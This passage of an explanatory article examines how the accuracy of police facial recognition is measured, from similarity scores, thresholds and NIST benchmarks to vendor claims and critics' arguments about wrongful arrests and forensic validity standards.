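# Facial recognition in criminal justice: how its accuracy is tested, claimed and disputed

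## How police face searches work and how their errors are counted

Facial recognition software compares pictures of faces and scores how alike they are. Police forces use it mostly to identify an unknown person, such as a robber on a shop's security footage. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, date the first fully automated system to 1973, but routine police searching began much later. Noyes and Moreton told a parliamentary committee, in *Written evidence (NTL0026)*, that London's Metropolitan Police could search its custody photographs by face from 2008 and that the UK's Police National Database gained the same function in 2013. British forces now run more than 25,000 searches a month on that database, according to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

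Police forces and governments defend the practice with accuracy figures. The same factsheet gives a live camera system an 89% chance of identifying someone on a police list and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of wrongly flagging a passer-by. Both figures come from a real test, but their implications for police work depend on what the testers counted and which settings they used.

### From a face to a score

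The software first finds the face in the picture and aligns it. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, called a template or an embedding. Developers train the network on photographs of many people whose identities are known, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce more similar lists than pictures of different people.

To compare two faces, the software compares their lists. A common measure is cosine similarity, which Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, used in their experiments on searches and witnesses. For two lists a and b it is

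similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up, and |a| is the length of a. Real lists run to hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to see the idea. The lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) score 0.

People can learn little from the numbers themselves. The network combines scars, expression, age and everything else visible into one list, as Kim and colleagues explain, and it is hard to tell afterwards which features produced a match.

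The score is also not a probability, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the two pictures show the same person. Each algorithm has its own scale. Grother works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these algorithms for the US government. In *Face Recognition* (2026), he describes running two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several of them. One recent algorithm gave 6803.72 and another gave 0.4118, and both were strong matches. An algorithm from 2014 gave 0.562, which was a failed match.

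### One against one, and one against many

Verification compares one face with one other face to check a claim about identity, as when a phone compares the person holding it with its owner. Identification compares a picture of an unknown person, the probe image, with every face in a set of known people, the gallery. Police mostly use this one-to-many comparison, and they use it in three forms.

Retrospective facial recognition, the most common of the three, is a search done after the event. The probe image usually comes from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media. In Britain the gallery is typically the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

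Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, a gallery that the police draw up for the occasion. If a face scores high enough, the system alerts officers nearby, who decide whether to stop the person. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it as of March 2026.

In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer uses a phone app to photograph someone on the spot, typically a person who cannot or will not give a name. South Wales and Gwent police use it, and the Metropolitan Police is trying it out.

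### Ten scores and a threshold

Somebody has to choose a match threshold, the score above which the system reports a possible match. Suppose a tester compares ten pairs of photographs and already knows whether each pair shows the same person. The scores in this example are made up.

- Five pairs show the same person: 0.92, 0.85, 0.78, 0.66, 0.52.
- Five pairs show two different people: 0.71, 0.58, 0.44, 0.31, 0.20.

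The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that score above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that score below it.

| Match threshold | Different-person pairs matched (FMR) | Same-person pairs missed (FNMR) | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 8 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 8 of 10 |
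| 0.75 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 8 of 10 |

Raising the threshold removes false matches but adds misses. A vendor could truthfully call this algorithm "80% accurate" at all three settings, even though the lowest wrongly matches innocent people and the highest misses offenders. The accuracy figure also depends on the mix of pairs tested. If the test included 990 more pairs of strangers with low scores and the threshold stayed at 0.75, the algorithm would judge 998 of 1,000 pairs correctly. It would then be "99.8% accurate" but still miss two in five same-person pairs.

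So either error rate means little without the other and the threshold used for both. The right threshold is a matter of policy. Phillips, Martin, Wilson and colleagues (2000), in *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems*, contrasted a bank, which would rather let a few impostors use the cash machine than annoy its customers, with the owner of a secure building, who would choose the reverse.

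Real scores for the same person and for different people overlap too, even with good photographs. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) tested NEC software for the Metropolitan and South Wales police at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. Apart from a pair of identical twins, the highest score between two different people was 0.653. In 13 of roughly 4,000 searches, the right person scored below that, often because of reflections in glasses or shadows over the eyes, so no threshold would have sorted every case correctly.

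### Counting errors in a search

A search makes one comparison for every image in the gallery, so even a tiny false match rate can add up. Testers therefore count whole searches, and they keep two situations apart. Either the person in the probe image is in the gallery, or the person is not, which makes it a target-absent search. The definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for such tests:

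- The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right person.
- The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is one minus the TPIR, in other words the misses.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of target-absent searches that still return someone above the threshold.

A difference in any of these rates between groups defined by race, sex or age is a demographic differential.

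The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured the trade-off between missed matches and false matches in the Cognitec software then in use on the Police National Database. The testers ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a gallery of about 180,000 images and 3,914 searches for people who were not.

| Match threshold | Target-absent searches that returned someone (FPIR) | Searches that found the right person (TPIR) |
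|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

For the same setting of this software, someone could quote 99.8% to praise it or 32.6% to attack it.

These definitions do not treat the return of an innocent person as a separate error when the offender is in the gallery. Under the ISO standard, such a search is a miss if the offender's face is not among the results and a success if it is, regardless of who else is returned. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with computer-generated faces, instead counts an incorrect match in such a search as a false positive, so "false positive rates" from different studies may not measure the same thing.

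An investigator with a match in hand wants to know something else again: how likely is this match to be wrong? That is the false discovery rate, the share of reported matches or alerts that are wrong. It cannot be read off the table, because it depends on how often the police search for people who are not in the gallery. Take 1,000 searches at the 0.80 setting. If half the probe images show someone in the gallery, the software returns about 495 right people and raises about 14 false matches, so fewer than 3% of its matches are wrong. If only 100 of the 1,000 do, it returns 99 right people and about 24 false matches, and roughly one match in five is wrong. The algorithm and the threshold are the same in both cases. (The sum leaves out wrong faces that turn up alongside the right one.)

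### Ranked lists always produce a name

All of this assumes that the system applies a threshold, but many police searches do not use one. They return a candidate list of the most similar faces in the gallery, ranked by score, for a person to review. Grother gives the example of a search that produces eight candidates, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. Without a threshold, the reviewer looks at all eight, whereas a threshold of 3.0 leaves only one.

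Unless a face search has a threshold, meaning a minimum similarity score, it always returns candidates. If the offender isn't in the gallery, the top-ranked candidate is someone else. When the National Physical Laboratory searched for people who weren't in the gallery, the chance of getting at least one candidate, called the false positive identification rate (FPIR), was 100% without a threshold and about 30% with a threshold of 0.70. ISO/IEC calls FPIR "not a meaningful metric" for systems that always return a fixed number of candidates.

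Mansfield set retrospective searches to return the top 200 faces and on-the-spot searches the top six, both without a threshold. The right person came first in every search, which is a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 100%. But that rate covers only searches for people who were in the gallery. With the same settings, a search for anyone else would have returned only wrong faces, 200 in a retrospective search and six in an on-the-spot search.

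There is still a decent argument for ranked lists, because a poor image can lower the right person's score without moving that person off the top of the list. In the thirteen low-scoring searches in Mansfield's test, the right person still ranked first, and a threshold strict enough to exclude every stranger would have discarded those correct answers. If a careful human looks at the list, the police may reasonably prefer extra wrong candidates to a lost lead. How many correct answers a threshold loses depends on the photographs. For his on-the-spot pictures, Mansfield calculated that a threshold of 0.66 would have lost five correct answers, and that searches for people outside the gallery would have returned no candidates, except for the identical twins. Those were fairly clear phone pictures, retaken if the subject blinked or the image blurred. A threshold would lose more correct answers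 with CCTV stills.

### Three kinds of test

To calculate any of these rates, testers need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who is in each image. How they get it largely determines what kind of test they can run. Phillips and colleagues set out three kinds of test in 2000, and ISO/IEC still uses those categories.

A technology evaluation, such as NIST's benchmarks, runs algorithms on stored images of known people. It is the best way to find out which algorithm is better at telling faces apart, because it is easy to repeat, can cover a very large number of comparisons and can test every algorithm on the same images. It does not measure how cameras, crowds or police officers affect the results.

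A scenario evaluation tests the whole system, including the camera, with volunteers in a staged setting that imitates a real use. It can show whether the technology is ready for that kind of use. Testers cannot repeat it exactly, because people do not walk past a camera the same way twice.

An operational evaluation measures how a particular system performs where it is used, on the people it is meant for. This kind of evaluation is the most directly relevant to police work. It is also the hardest to do, because in real use nobody knows who most of the people are.

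In live recognition, it is hard to know which matches are correct. Mansfield's study partly solved this problem by using volunteers. In the summer of 2022, his team sent volunteers from a group of 405 through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge at every pass, so the team knew who had walked by and when. They later replayed the footage against a test watchlist. Because the streets and cameras were real, the study is much better evidence than a laboratory test. But tens of thousands of other people also walked past on each London day, and the system matched some of them to faces on the test watchlist. Mansfield had to discard those matches because he had no way to know which were correct.

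The 2025 test of the Cognitec software reused the volunteers' photographs from that study. Its stated aim was to assess the algorithm "in an operational setting", but its own label, technology evaluation, is the accurate one because the probe images were posed photographs, phone pictures and selfies, with no stills from crime footage. No officer in either study looked at the candidates and decided whether any of them matched.

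### From a camera still to an arrest

In an imaginary example, a ceiling camera films a shop robbery. The rates above measure the software's part in the investigation that follows, but mistakes can also happen before and after the software is used.

1. A detective picks a still from the footage. The face may be small, blurred or turned away. A bad image can hide the right person, and it can also make strangers look alike to the software: Grother shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels getting a high score against somebody else.

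2. The software looks for the face and computes its list of numbers. It may fail to find the eyes, or pick up the wrong face. The National Physical Laboratory marked the eyes by hand in 28 probe images where the first result looked odd, in some cases because a small face in the background had caused a false recognition.

3. The software compares the robber's list with the gallery. If the police have never photographed the robber, no correct answer exists. Records can be wrong as well, for instance when one person appears under two identities.

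4. The system returns its results. Too high a threshold drops the robber from them, and a ranked list without a threshold supplies look-alikes whether or not the robber is there.

5. A trained operator compares the candidates with the still and either picks one or rejects them all. The list may be long. In the Michigan case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested, it had 243 faces and the examiner chose the ninth, as Argueta and colleagues recount.

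6. An investigating officer receives the name. *Police use of facial recognition* describes a match as one piece of intelligence, which the officer must weigh with the rest of the evidence. An officer in a hurry may take it as the answer.

7. In the United States, police may then put the candidate's photograph in a lineup with five others and show it to a witness. This looks like an independent check, but it is only partly one. The software chose the candidate for resembling the robber, so an innocent candidate may well look more like the robber than the other five do. A 2026 Indiana law forbids a lineup in these circumstances unless the police have other evidence against the person.

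8. The police make an arrest. In many of the known wrongful arrests, according to Argueta and colleagues, the witness's choice from the lineup appears to have been the only evidence.

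## The case that the technology is accurate enough for police work

The companies that sell face search and most of the police forces that use it accept that mistakes can happen between the camera still and the arrest, but they argue that the software is rarely to blame. Independent tests show that good algorithms almost always find the right face among millions, and the algorithms keep improving. A match only gives detectives a name to look into. Older ways of getting a name, such as asking a witness or passing a still around the station, are much less reliable.

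Most of the test evidence comes from NIST, which says in *Face Technology Evaluations* that its tests are meant to help the US government and law enforcement agencies decide "where and how facial recognition technology can best be deployed". Vendors advertise the results heavily. In August 2026 the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its newest algorithm had come first in every mugshot search NIST runs, and offered this as proof of "exceptional accuracy at a national scale".

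### How NIST tests an algorithm

NIST called the programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test until July 2023, when it split it into one programme for recognising people and another for analysing pictures, for example to estimate someone's age. The old name still appears in sales material and research papers. Entry is free and open to developers anywhere.

1. A developer sends NIST a compiled program that fits a standard interface. NIST can run the program but cannot see how it works. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, a report from 2019, describes the entries as prototypes from the laboratories of mostly commercial suppliers, so a police force may own something different from what NIST tested.

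2. NIST runs the program on photographs that it keeps from developers, which stops them from tuning an algorithm to the test.

3. NIST builds a gallery. The largest holds one mugshot of each of 12 million people, as NIST (2021) explains. A gallery of 3 million is for testing the effect of ageing, with mugshots taken up to 18 years after the first one. Other tests take photographs from airport immigration lanes and traveller kiosks and search them against portraits of visa quality.

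4. NIST searches the gallery with photographs of people who are in it and of people who are not.

5. For each algorithm, NIST finds the threshold at which a chosen share of the target-absent searches returns someone. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score* gives that share as 0.3%. NIST then counts how often the algorithm misses people who are in the gallery, and ranks the algorithms by their misses.

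6. NIST also publishes a ranking without any threshold, based on where the right person comes in the candidate list.

Because of step 5, all the algorithms in the threshold ranking have the same false positive identification rate (FPIR), which NIST chose. Developers compete to miss the fewest matches at that rate.

Most police investigations should be judged by the scores without a threshold. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) recommends these scores for uses where people review the most similar faces, and gives a police investigation after an event as its example. It recommends the threshold scores for automated uses such as boarding an aircraft, where false positives must be rare. A vendor that quotes a low false positive rate to a detective unit is therefore probably quoting the threshold scores, and the rate won't hold if the unit works from ranked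 lists without a threshold.

The photographs matter as much as the settings. The mugshots show American adults facing the camera in controlled conditions, and the visa photographs are of similar quality. An officer takes the border pictures with a webcam, often in a hurry and sometimes against strong light. The kiosk pictures are worse because nobody supervises them and many travellers are looking down, but even these travellers are cooperating. ROC (2025), an American vendor, advertised itself as the top Western company for "investigative search" based on searches of immigration-lane and kiosk photographs against 1.6 million people, although few robbers are photographed in those conditions.

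### What the scores are

Facial recognition has improved very quickly. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018), whose main test set held 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, reported massive gains in accuracy since 2013. Machine Design's *Facial recognition software improves* reported that 0.2% of searches failed in 2018, about a twentieth of the 2014 rate.

By March 2023 the best algorithm missed 0.12% of people in the 12-million mugshot gallery, with the false positive identification rate (FPIR) set at 0.3%, according to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's summary of NIST's results. In July 2024 ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* reported that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% at a stricter FPIR of 0.1%. IDEMIA has led the 12-million mugshot test since August 2026, and says it has cut its errors on border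 photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. Its announcement gives only ranks and that relative improvement, not error rates or thresholds.

These figures are easy to misreport. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported the 2023 result as a correct match for 99.88% of 12 million faces, but 12 million is the size of the gallery, and 99.88% is a percentage of searches. Kim and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.13% against 12.4 million people for visa and border photographs, but NIST's gallery of that size holds mugshots.

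The scores are impressive even when read correctly. A police force might run 1,000 searches, of which only 100 were for people in the gallery. If its software did as well on the force's own pictures as the 2023 leader did on mugshots, it would find practically all of those 100 people and return a stranger in about three of the other 900 searches. Roughly one match in 40 would be wrong. The same calculation for the Cognitec software at its 0.80 setting gave one in five. On these figures, a force with a leading algorithm and a strict threshold would waste little time on false leads, even if most of its offenders had never been photographed.

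The most recent figures with known settings are for one-to-one comparison. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) reports NIST's results as of 19 October 2026, when the table listed one algorithm from each of 451 developers. In each row, NIST fixed the false match rate (FMR) and measured how often the algorithm missed a true match.

| Photographs compared | FMR, fixed by NIST | Misses (FNMR), best algorithm | Misses (FNMR), median algorithm |
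|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 0.001% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 0.001% | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa with border | 0.0001% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa with border, heads turned at least 45° apart | 0.0001% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border with border | 0.0001% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border with kiosk | 0.001% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The table supports the vendors against two old complaints, that the technology fails when people age or turn their heads. Twelve years of ageing made no real difference to the best mugshot score, and a 45-degree turn of the head made the best algorithm only slightly less accurate. The leading algorithms seem close to the limit of accuracy on good photographs, since the best mugshot figure was already 0.21% in March 2023. Grother points out that some people are in the mugshot records under two identities, so some of the remaining false matches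 are correct matches counted as errors.

When vendors argue that "the technology" is accurate, they usually mean the best algorithm. The median algorithm does much worse on harder pictures, and on border photographs it misses about 17 times as many people as the best one. A police force therefore can't claim the best algorithm's accuracy unless it has bought that software and keeps it up to date. Grother himself lists old algorithms still in use as a risk and tells buyers to update them regularly.

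The type of photograph also greatly affects the accuracy of the leading algorithms. The lowest miss rate on kiosk photographs is about 17 times the lowest on mugshots. Searches show a similar pattern. NEC's *NIST Validation* lists results from 2022 in which one algorithm missed 0.17% of people with a mugshot as the probe image and 1.2% with a webcam picture, at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1% in both cases.

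Grother's own answer to the question of how accurate face recognition is goes further than most sales brochures. He says a face search will succeed 100% of the time, if

- the algorithm is a recent leading one,
- the person is in the database,
- the stored photograph is not too old,
- nobody has manipulated the image, and
- the image has only limited quality problems.

He adds caveats about twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks and demographic differences. He put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and used ten algorithms to search for it with other pictures of himself. They ranked him first, with high scores, for pictures that included a full profile and a face in shadow. On some other pictures, nearly all of them failed to find him. In one case only one algorithm, a Chinese one, found him, and it ranked him 15th. One man's photographs can't give an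 error rate, but they show that the leading algorithms can now match pictures very different from passport-style portraits.

A police force can choose its algorithm, but it usually can't choose the quality of the image and often can't know whether the offender is in the database. Grother's answer is therefore good evidence that the software is accurate, but weaker evidence that any particular search will be.

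### Are faces more reliable than fingerprints?

Maria Cuellar of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues make perhaps the boldest version of the case in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, where they compare face recognition with forensic methods that courts have accepted for decades.

| Type of error | Faces | Fingerprints | Firearms |
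|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1.01% |
| False negatives | 0.06% | 7.5% | 0.37% |

If the figures in the table are taken at face value, fingerprint examiners wrongly link two people a thousand times as often as the software does, and firearms examiners wrongly link two guns ten thousand times as often. Cuellar and her colleagues conclude that face recognition is much more accurate than many traditional methods, even on the worst images in their own experiment with computer-generated faces. They want police to treat it as a useful investigative tool, provided it is properly validated and regulated. They also warn that their figures for face recognition apply to high-quality images and that the studies behind the table have been criticized for their methods.

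A bigger problem with the face figure is that 0.0001% is a test setting. Cuellar and her colleagues took the figure from a NIST report on one-to-one verification. In those tests, NIST adjusts each algorithm's threshold until one comparison in a million between different people counts as a match, and then measures the misses. Grother still presents one-to-one progress in 2026 as misses at that fixed false match rate. The pair of numbers in the comparison, 0.0001% and 0.06%, also appears in Neurotechnology's record of the March 2023 results, as the best score on visa photographs. The worst algorithm in that test also had a false match rate of 0.0001%.

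The 0.06% is a measured rate, and it is remarkably low. At that strict setting, the best algorithm failed to link two visa photographs of the same person only six times in 10,000. But the false positive row lists a number NIST chose alongside numbers that researchers observed.

The fingerprint and firearm figures come from experiments in which working examiners compared pairs of marks. In the fingerprint study, published in 2011, 169 examiners compared marks like those left at crime scenes with prints taken deliberately, and they could decline to decide. In the firearms study, examiners called about a third of the comparisons between different guns inconclusive. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which reviewed forensic methods for the White House in 2016, excluded those answers and calculated a false positive rate of about 1.5% instead of 1%. An algorithm with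 a fixed threshold cannot decline to decide, because every score falls on one side or the other.

The material differed too. A visa photograph is closer to a carefully inked fingerprint than to a smudged print left on a window frame. A fairer comparison would score trained face examiners' final decisions on crime-scene stills, or test face software against fingerprint search software.

The rate in the table is also for a single comparison, whereas a police search makes millions. When the person is not in the gallery, the average number of false matches is roughly

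false matches per search = number of people in the gallery × FMR

At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, a search of 12 million people would return an average of 12 wrong faces, and almost every search would return somebody. Lowering the false positive identification rate (FPIR) to 0.3% in a gallery of that size requires an FMR of about one in four billion, which is 4,000 times stricter. The leading algorithms' search scores show that they can do this with mugshots. Those scores are a much better argument for police use than the one-in-a-million FMR, which is often written as 0.0001% and which someone could easily mistake for the chance that a police match is wrong.

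The comparison shows that software can tell apart good photographs of different people extremely well, which NIST's other tests had already established, but it doesn't show that a face match is more reliable than a fingerprint identification.

### Only a lead, and better than memory

Police leaders usually add that the software doesn't have to be perfect, because nobody goes to prison based only on its results. James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2019 that a computer match alone could not justify an arrest. The Home Office similarly calls a match one piece of intelligence among others. Detectives already work from anonymous calls and half-remembered descriptions, many of them wrong, and they are supposed to check them all. If they check face matches too, a wrong one wastes some time and perhaps leads to an awkward conversation, while a correct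 one may identify a violent offender whom nobody else could name.

This argument is reasonable, and it fits how the software handles difficult pictures. In its 2019 tests, NIST found that at least 5% of images produced scores weak enough to need a human decision. A force that used only strong automatic matches would discard those cases. But the argument relies heavily on the people who check the software's results, and NIST's algorithm scores don't measure how well they do that.

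The alternatives to facial recognition look unreliable. The Innocence Project, an American group that works to free wrongly convicted people, has found mistaken eyewitness identification in about seven in ten of the US convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. People are also poor at matching strangers' faces, even with both pictures in front of them. Kim and colleagues cite research from 2007 in which algorithms beat the average person at comparing pairs of faces, mainly on easier pairs, and work from 2010 in which an algorithm outperformed thousands of customs inspectors on straightforward comparisons. Today's algorithms are far better than the ones tested then.

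The DNA figure, however, counts causes among known wrongful convictions. It doesn't measure how often witnesses are wrong, so it can't be compared with a NIST score. The two methods also do different jobs, since the software can search millions of faces but doesn't have the information of a witness who saw the robbery. Replacing an officer's hunch about a blurry still with a good search may well reduce mistakes. Adding a search to a witness's evidence might reduce mistakes if the witness independently checks the match, or increase them if the witness just picks the look-alike that the software found.

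### What the police say they gain

Police forces also point to results. O'Neill reported that New York detectives requested 7,024 face searches in 2018. The searches returned possible matches in 1,851 cases, which led to 998 arrests. In London, the Metropolitan Police reported 580 arrests using live facial recognition in the 12 months to September 2024, including those of 52 registered sex offenders who had broken their conditions. The Home Office's figure of more than 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database is part of the same argument.

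These numbers count different things. The British monthly total counts searches, including those that found nobody. New York's 1,851 counts cases in which the unit found a candidate, about a quarter of the requests, and some of those candidates may have been wrong. The 998 counts arrests, about one for every seven requests. It doesn't show how many of the people arrested were guilty, or how many the detectives would have found anyway from a licence plate or a phone record. Dividing 998 by 1,851 doesn't give an accuracy rate, because police may make no arrest after a correct match and may arrest an innocent person after a wrong one.

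The London arrests are better evidence that the software picked out the right people. The watchlist contains people the police already want to find, and officers can check someone's identity in the street before arresting them. An arrest on an outstanding warrant is a real result even if no new conviction follows. But the total leaves out people officers stopped by mistake and wanted people who walked past the cameras unnoticed. It also can't show how many of the 580 the police would have caught if the same officers had spent those hours on ordinary work.

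Facial recognition can still help police. A detective with a clear doorbell picture and no other clue has little to lose from a careful search, and some of New York's 998 arrests very probably began with such a search. To measure the benefit, a police force would have to compare similar cases with and without a face search and follow them through to the verdict.

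## The case that its reliability in police work is unproven

The leading critics don't dispute NIST's scores. They object that the scores measure only the software, while police also use a good deal of human judgment to identify people, and that nobody has measured how often police identify the wrong person this way.

Clare Garvie, a researcher then at Georgetown University's law school in Washington, made this case at length in the Georgetown Law Center on Privacy & Technology's *A Forensic Without the Science* in 2022. She drew on 20,000 documents from freedom-of-information requests, according to Security Management's *New Research Identifies Weaknesses in Policies, Procedures*, and on research in computer science, psychology and forensic science. Her argument goes roughly like this:

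1. Police don't identify anyone with an algorithm alone. An officer picks a photograph, picks a database, perhaps edits the photograph, runs the search and then reviews the candidates.
2. Tests such as NIST's measure only the search.
3. The error rate of the search doesn't reveal the error rate of the whole process.
4. Nobody has tested the whole process on realistic cases with known answers.
5. So nobody knows how often it names the wrong person.
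6. Police and courts shouldn't treat a method as reliable if nobody knows its error rate.

There is good evidence that human choices affect search results. In a 2023 article for NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, Garvie described how officers had edited photographs before searching. They had pasted someone else's eyes over a suspect's closed ones, replaced an open mouth with the lower half of a face from the internet, and combined poor pictures of two different people. New York police have also searched with a photograph of a celebrity instead of the suspect. The algorithm can't distinguish the suspect's features from those added by editing, so a high score may partly result from the edit. Garvie added in an affidavit that results may vary widely with the choices made at each step. NIST's tests don't cover these practices, though the examples don't show how common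 they are.

The tests also don't measure how well people choose from the results. Gerchick and Cagle of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) imagine a law that lets police use only systems with a true positive rate above 98%. Even with such a system, the right face could be one of hundreds in the results, and the officer could pick the wrong one.

If the system applies a threshold and the reviewer sees only the faces that pass it, a vendor could correctly argue that the reviewer can only remove false matches, so the whole process must produce fewer of them than the software does. But with a ranked list and no threshold, the software only orders the faces, and the reviewer decides whether any of them matches. Suppose two police forces use the same software with no threshold, so both can truthfully quote the same NIST score, and each runs 1,000 target-absent searches. If reviewers wrongly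 pick somebody in 5% of searches at one force and 30% at the other (both percentages are invented), the first force produces 50 innocent suspects and the second produces 300.

Garvie also argues that the software and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the review less useful as a second check. Many algorithms give a wrong candidate a higher score if that person shares the suspect's race, sex and age, and people confuse faces in much the same way. The reviewer may also see each candidate's arrest record next to the photograph, and may end up choosing someone because their record fits the crime rather than because their face matches.

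Garvie wrote in 2023 that no study had comprehensively evaluated the combination of algorithm and human decision that makes up a typical police search. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, wrote that research on real-world impact was still missing and was difficult for independent researchers to do.

All this supports the claim that the method is unproven. Georgetown's summary goes further and calls face recognition, as police now use it, "likely an unreliable source of identity evidence". That doesn't follow from the lack of a study, because an unmeasured error rate might be low. Edited photographs and weak reviewers are reasons to worry, but like NIST's scores, they are evidence about only parts of the process.

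### Even the software's score may not carry over

Canmetin and her co-authors, of the Oxford Internet Institute, also doubt the part of the process that NIST does test. They give three reasons why benchmark scores may overstate the software's accuracy: the photographs are too good, the databases are too small, and the people in them don't represent the people police search for or scan.

The objection that NIST's test galleries are too small applies more to some police searches than to others. NIST's largest gallery, of 12 million mugshots, is not much smaller than Britain's Police National Database. But Clearview AI, an American company, sells police a search of pictures from the internet, and had more than 30 billion of them by 2023. Accuracy measured on NIST's gallery is weak evidence of accuracy in a search that large.

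The National Physical Laboratory's test, which the Metropolitan Police relies on to justify its live cameras, is Canmetin and colleagues' example of poor representation. It included few people aged 12 to 18 and no younger children, although Canmetin and colleagues point to concern about police stopping schoolchildren after live alerts.

### What would count as proof

Garvie's standard comes from *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a review by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). By then, DNA testing had cleared 342 convicted people, and many of their convictions had relied partly on forensic experts who overstated what a similarity between two samples meant. PCAST set out two requirements for any method that compares features, such as fingerprints or marks on bullets.

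A method has *foundational validity* if studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. It is repeatable if the same examiner gets the same result each time from the same source material, and reproducible if different examiners agree. It is accurate if examiners get the right answer both when two samples share a source and when they don't.

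*Validity as applied* means that the examiner in a particular case can use the method reliably, has done so, and claims no more than the studies support.

PCAST accepted that the analysis of DNA from a single person is foundationally valid, with a tiny chance that two people's profiles match by coincidence. But laboratories also mix up and contaminate samples, and PCAST warned that these errors may be hundreds of times more common than chance matches. Quoting only the chance of a coincidence therefore badly understates the risk of a wrong result. Critics think police make the same mistake when they quote an algorithm's false match rate.

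PCAST didn't evaluate facial recognition, but it included visual images among the things that examiners compare. How its standard applies to face searches depends on whether they are objective or subjective. An objective method follows a fixed procedure at every step, with little or no judgment, and researchers can validate the steps separately. A subjective method relies on people to make important decisions, so researchers must test the people as well as the rest of the method. They do this with a black-box study, in which many examiners judge many samples and researchers who know the answers count the mistakes. In a later addendum, PCAST called such testing the only way to establish that a subjective method is valid.

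The algorithm on its own is objective, and NIST's tests largely validate it for the kinds of photographs they use. Garvie counts the police search as subjective because it involves "significant human judgment", and she seems right about any search in which an officer picks a face from a list. A system that took unedited pictures and reported only matches above a fixed threshold would not be subjective in this way, and tests like NIST's could validate it if they used photographs like those police submit.

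For a validation study, PCAST asks that

- enough examiners take part, and the samples are as poor as those in real cases and come from the relevant populations,
- the examiners, and anyone they deal with, don't know the right answers,
- the researchers fix the design and the analysis in advance,
- the people who run or oversee the study have no stake in the result,
- other scientists can check the data, software and results, and
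- separate groups repeat the work and reach similar conclusions.

NIST's algorithm tests are large and independent, but no examiners take part in them, and outsiders can't inspect the photographs or the code.

The study also has to be large. If examiners make no mistakes in n independent tests, the true error rate p could still plausibly be as high as the value that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Ten tests in a row without an error could still happen one time in 20 if the true error rate were 26%. For 100 tests, the equivalent rate is 3%. To show that reviewers wrongly accept a stranger less than once in 1,000 decisions, a study would need about 3,000 such decisions without an error.

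Counting the mistakes that have come to light is no substitute for this work. PCAST describes a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit who testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the bureau had made about 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of only one mistake. The witness had assumed that every mistake gets discovered. A police force that runs thousands of face searches and knows of one wrongful arrest would be making the same assumption if it calculated an error rate from those numbers. Garvie counted five wrongful arrests in the United States in 2023, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen in June 2026. These are minimum figures, but critics can't use them to show a high error rate either, because nobody knows how many false matches went unnoticed or how many matches were correct.

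Validity as applied is also doubtful. Garvie writes that most American jurisdictions require no training or certificate for the officer who reviews the candidates. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, a specialist body, recommends six months of full-time supervised training for reviewers and 24 months for examiners who give forensic conclusions. Most jurisdictions also don't require notes on how the officer reached a decision, according to Garvie. Without notes, nobody can check later whether the officer compared the faces properly or just took the first candidate.

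Some forensic scientists have objected that too much attention to examiners' biases and black-box studies could distract from the better goal of replacing human judgment with objective methods. The objection has some force for facial recognition, since the software is improving quickly and people aren't. But as long as police keep a person in the process, someone has to test how well that person does.

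### Does a mere lead need a known error rate?

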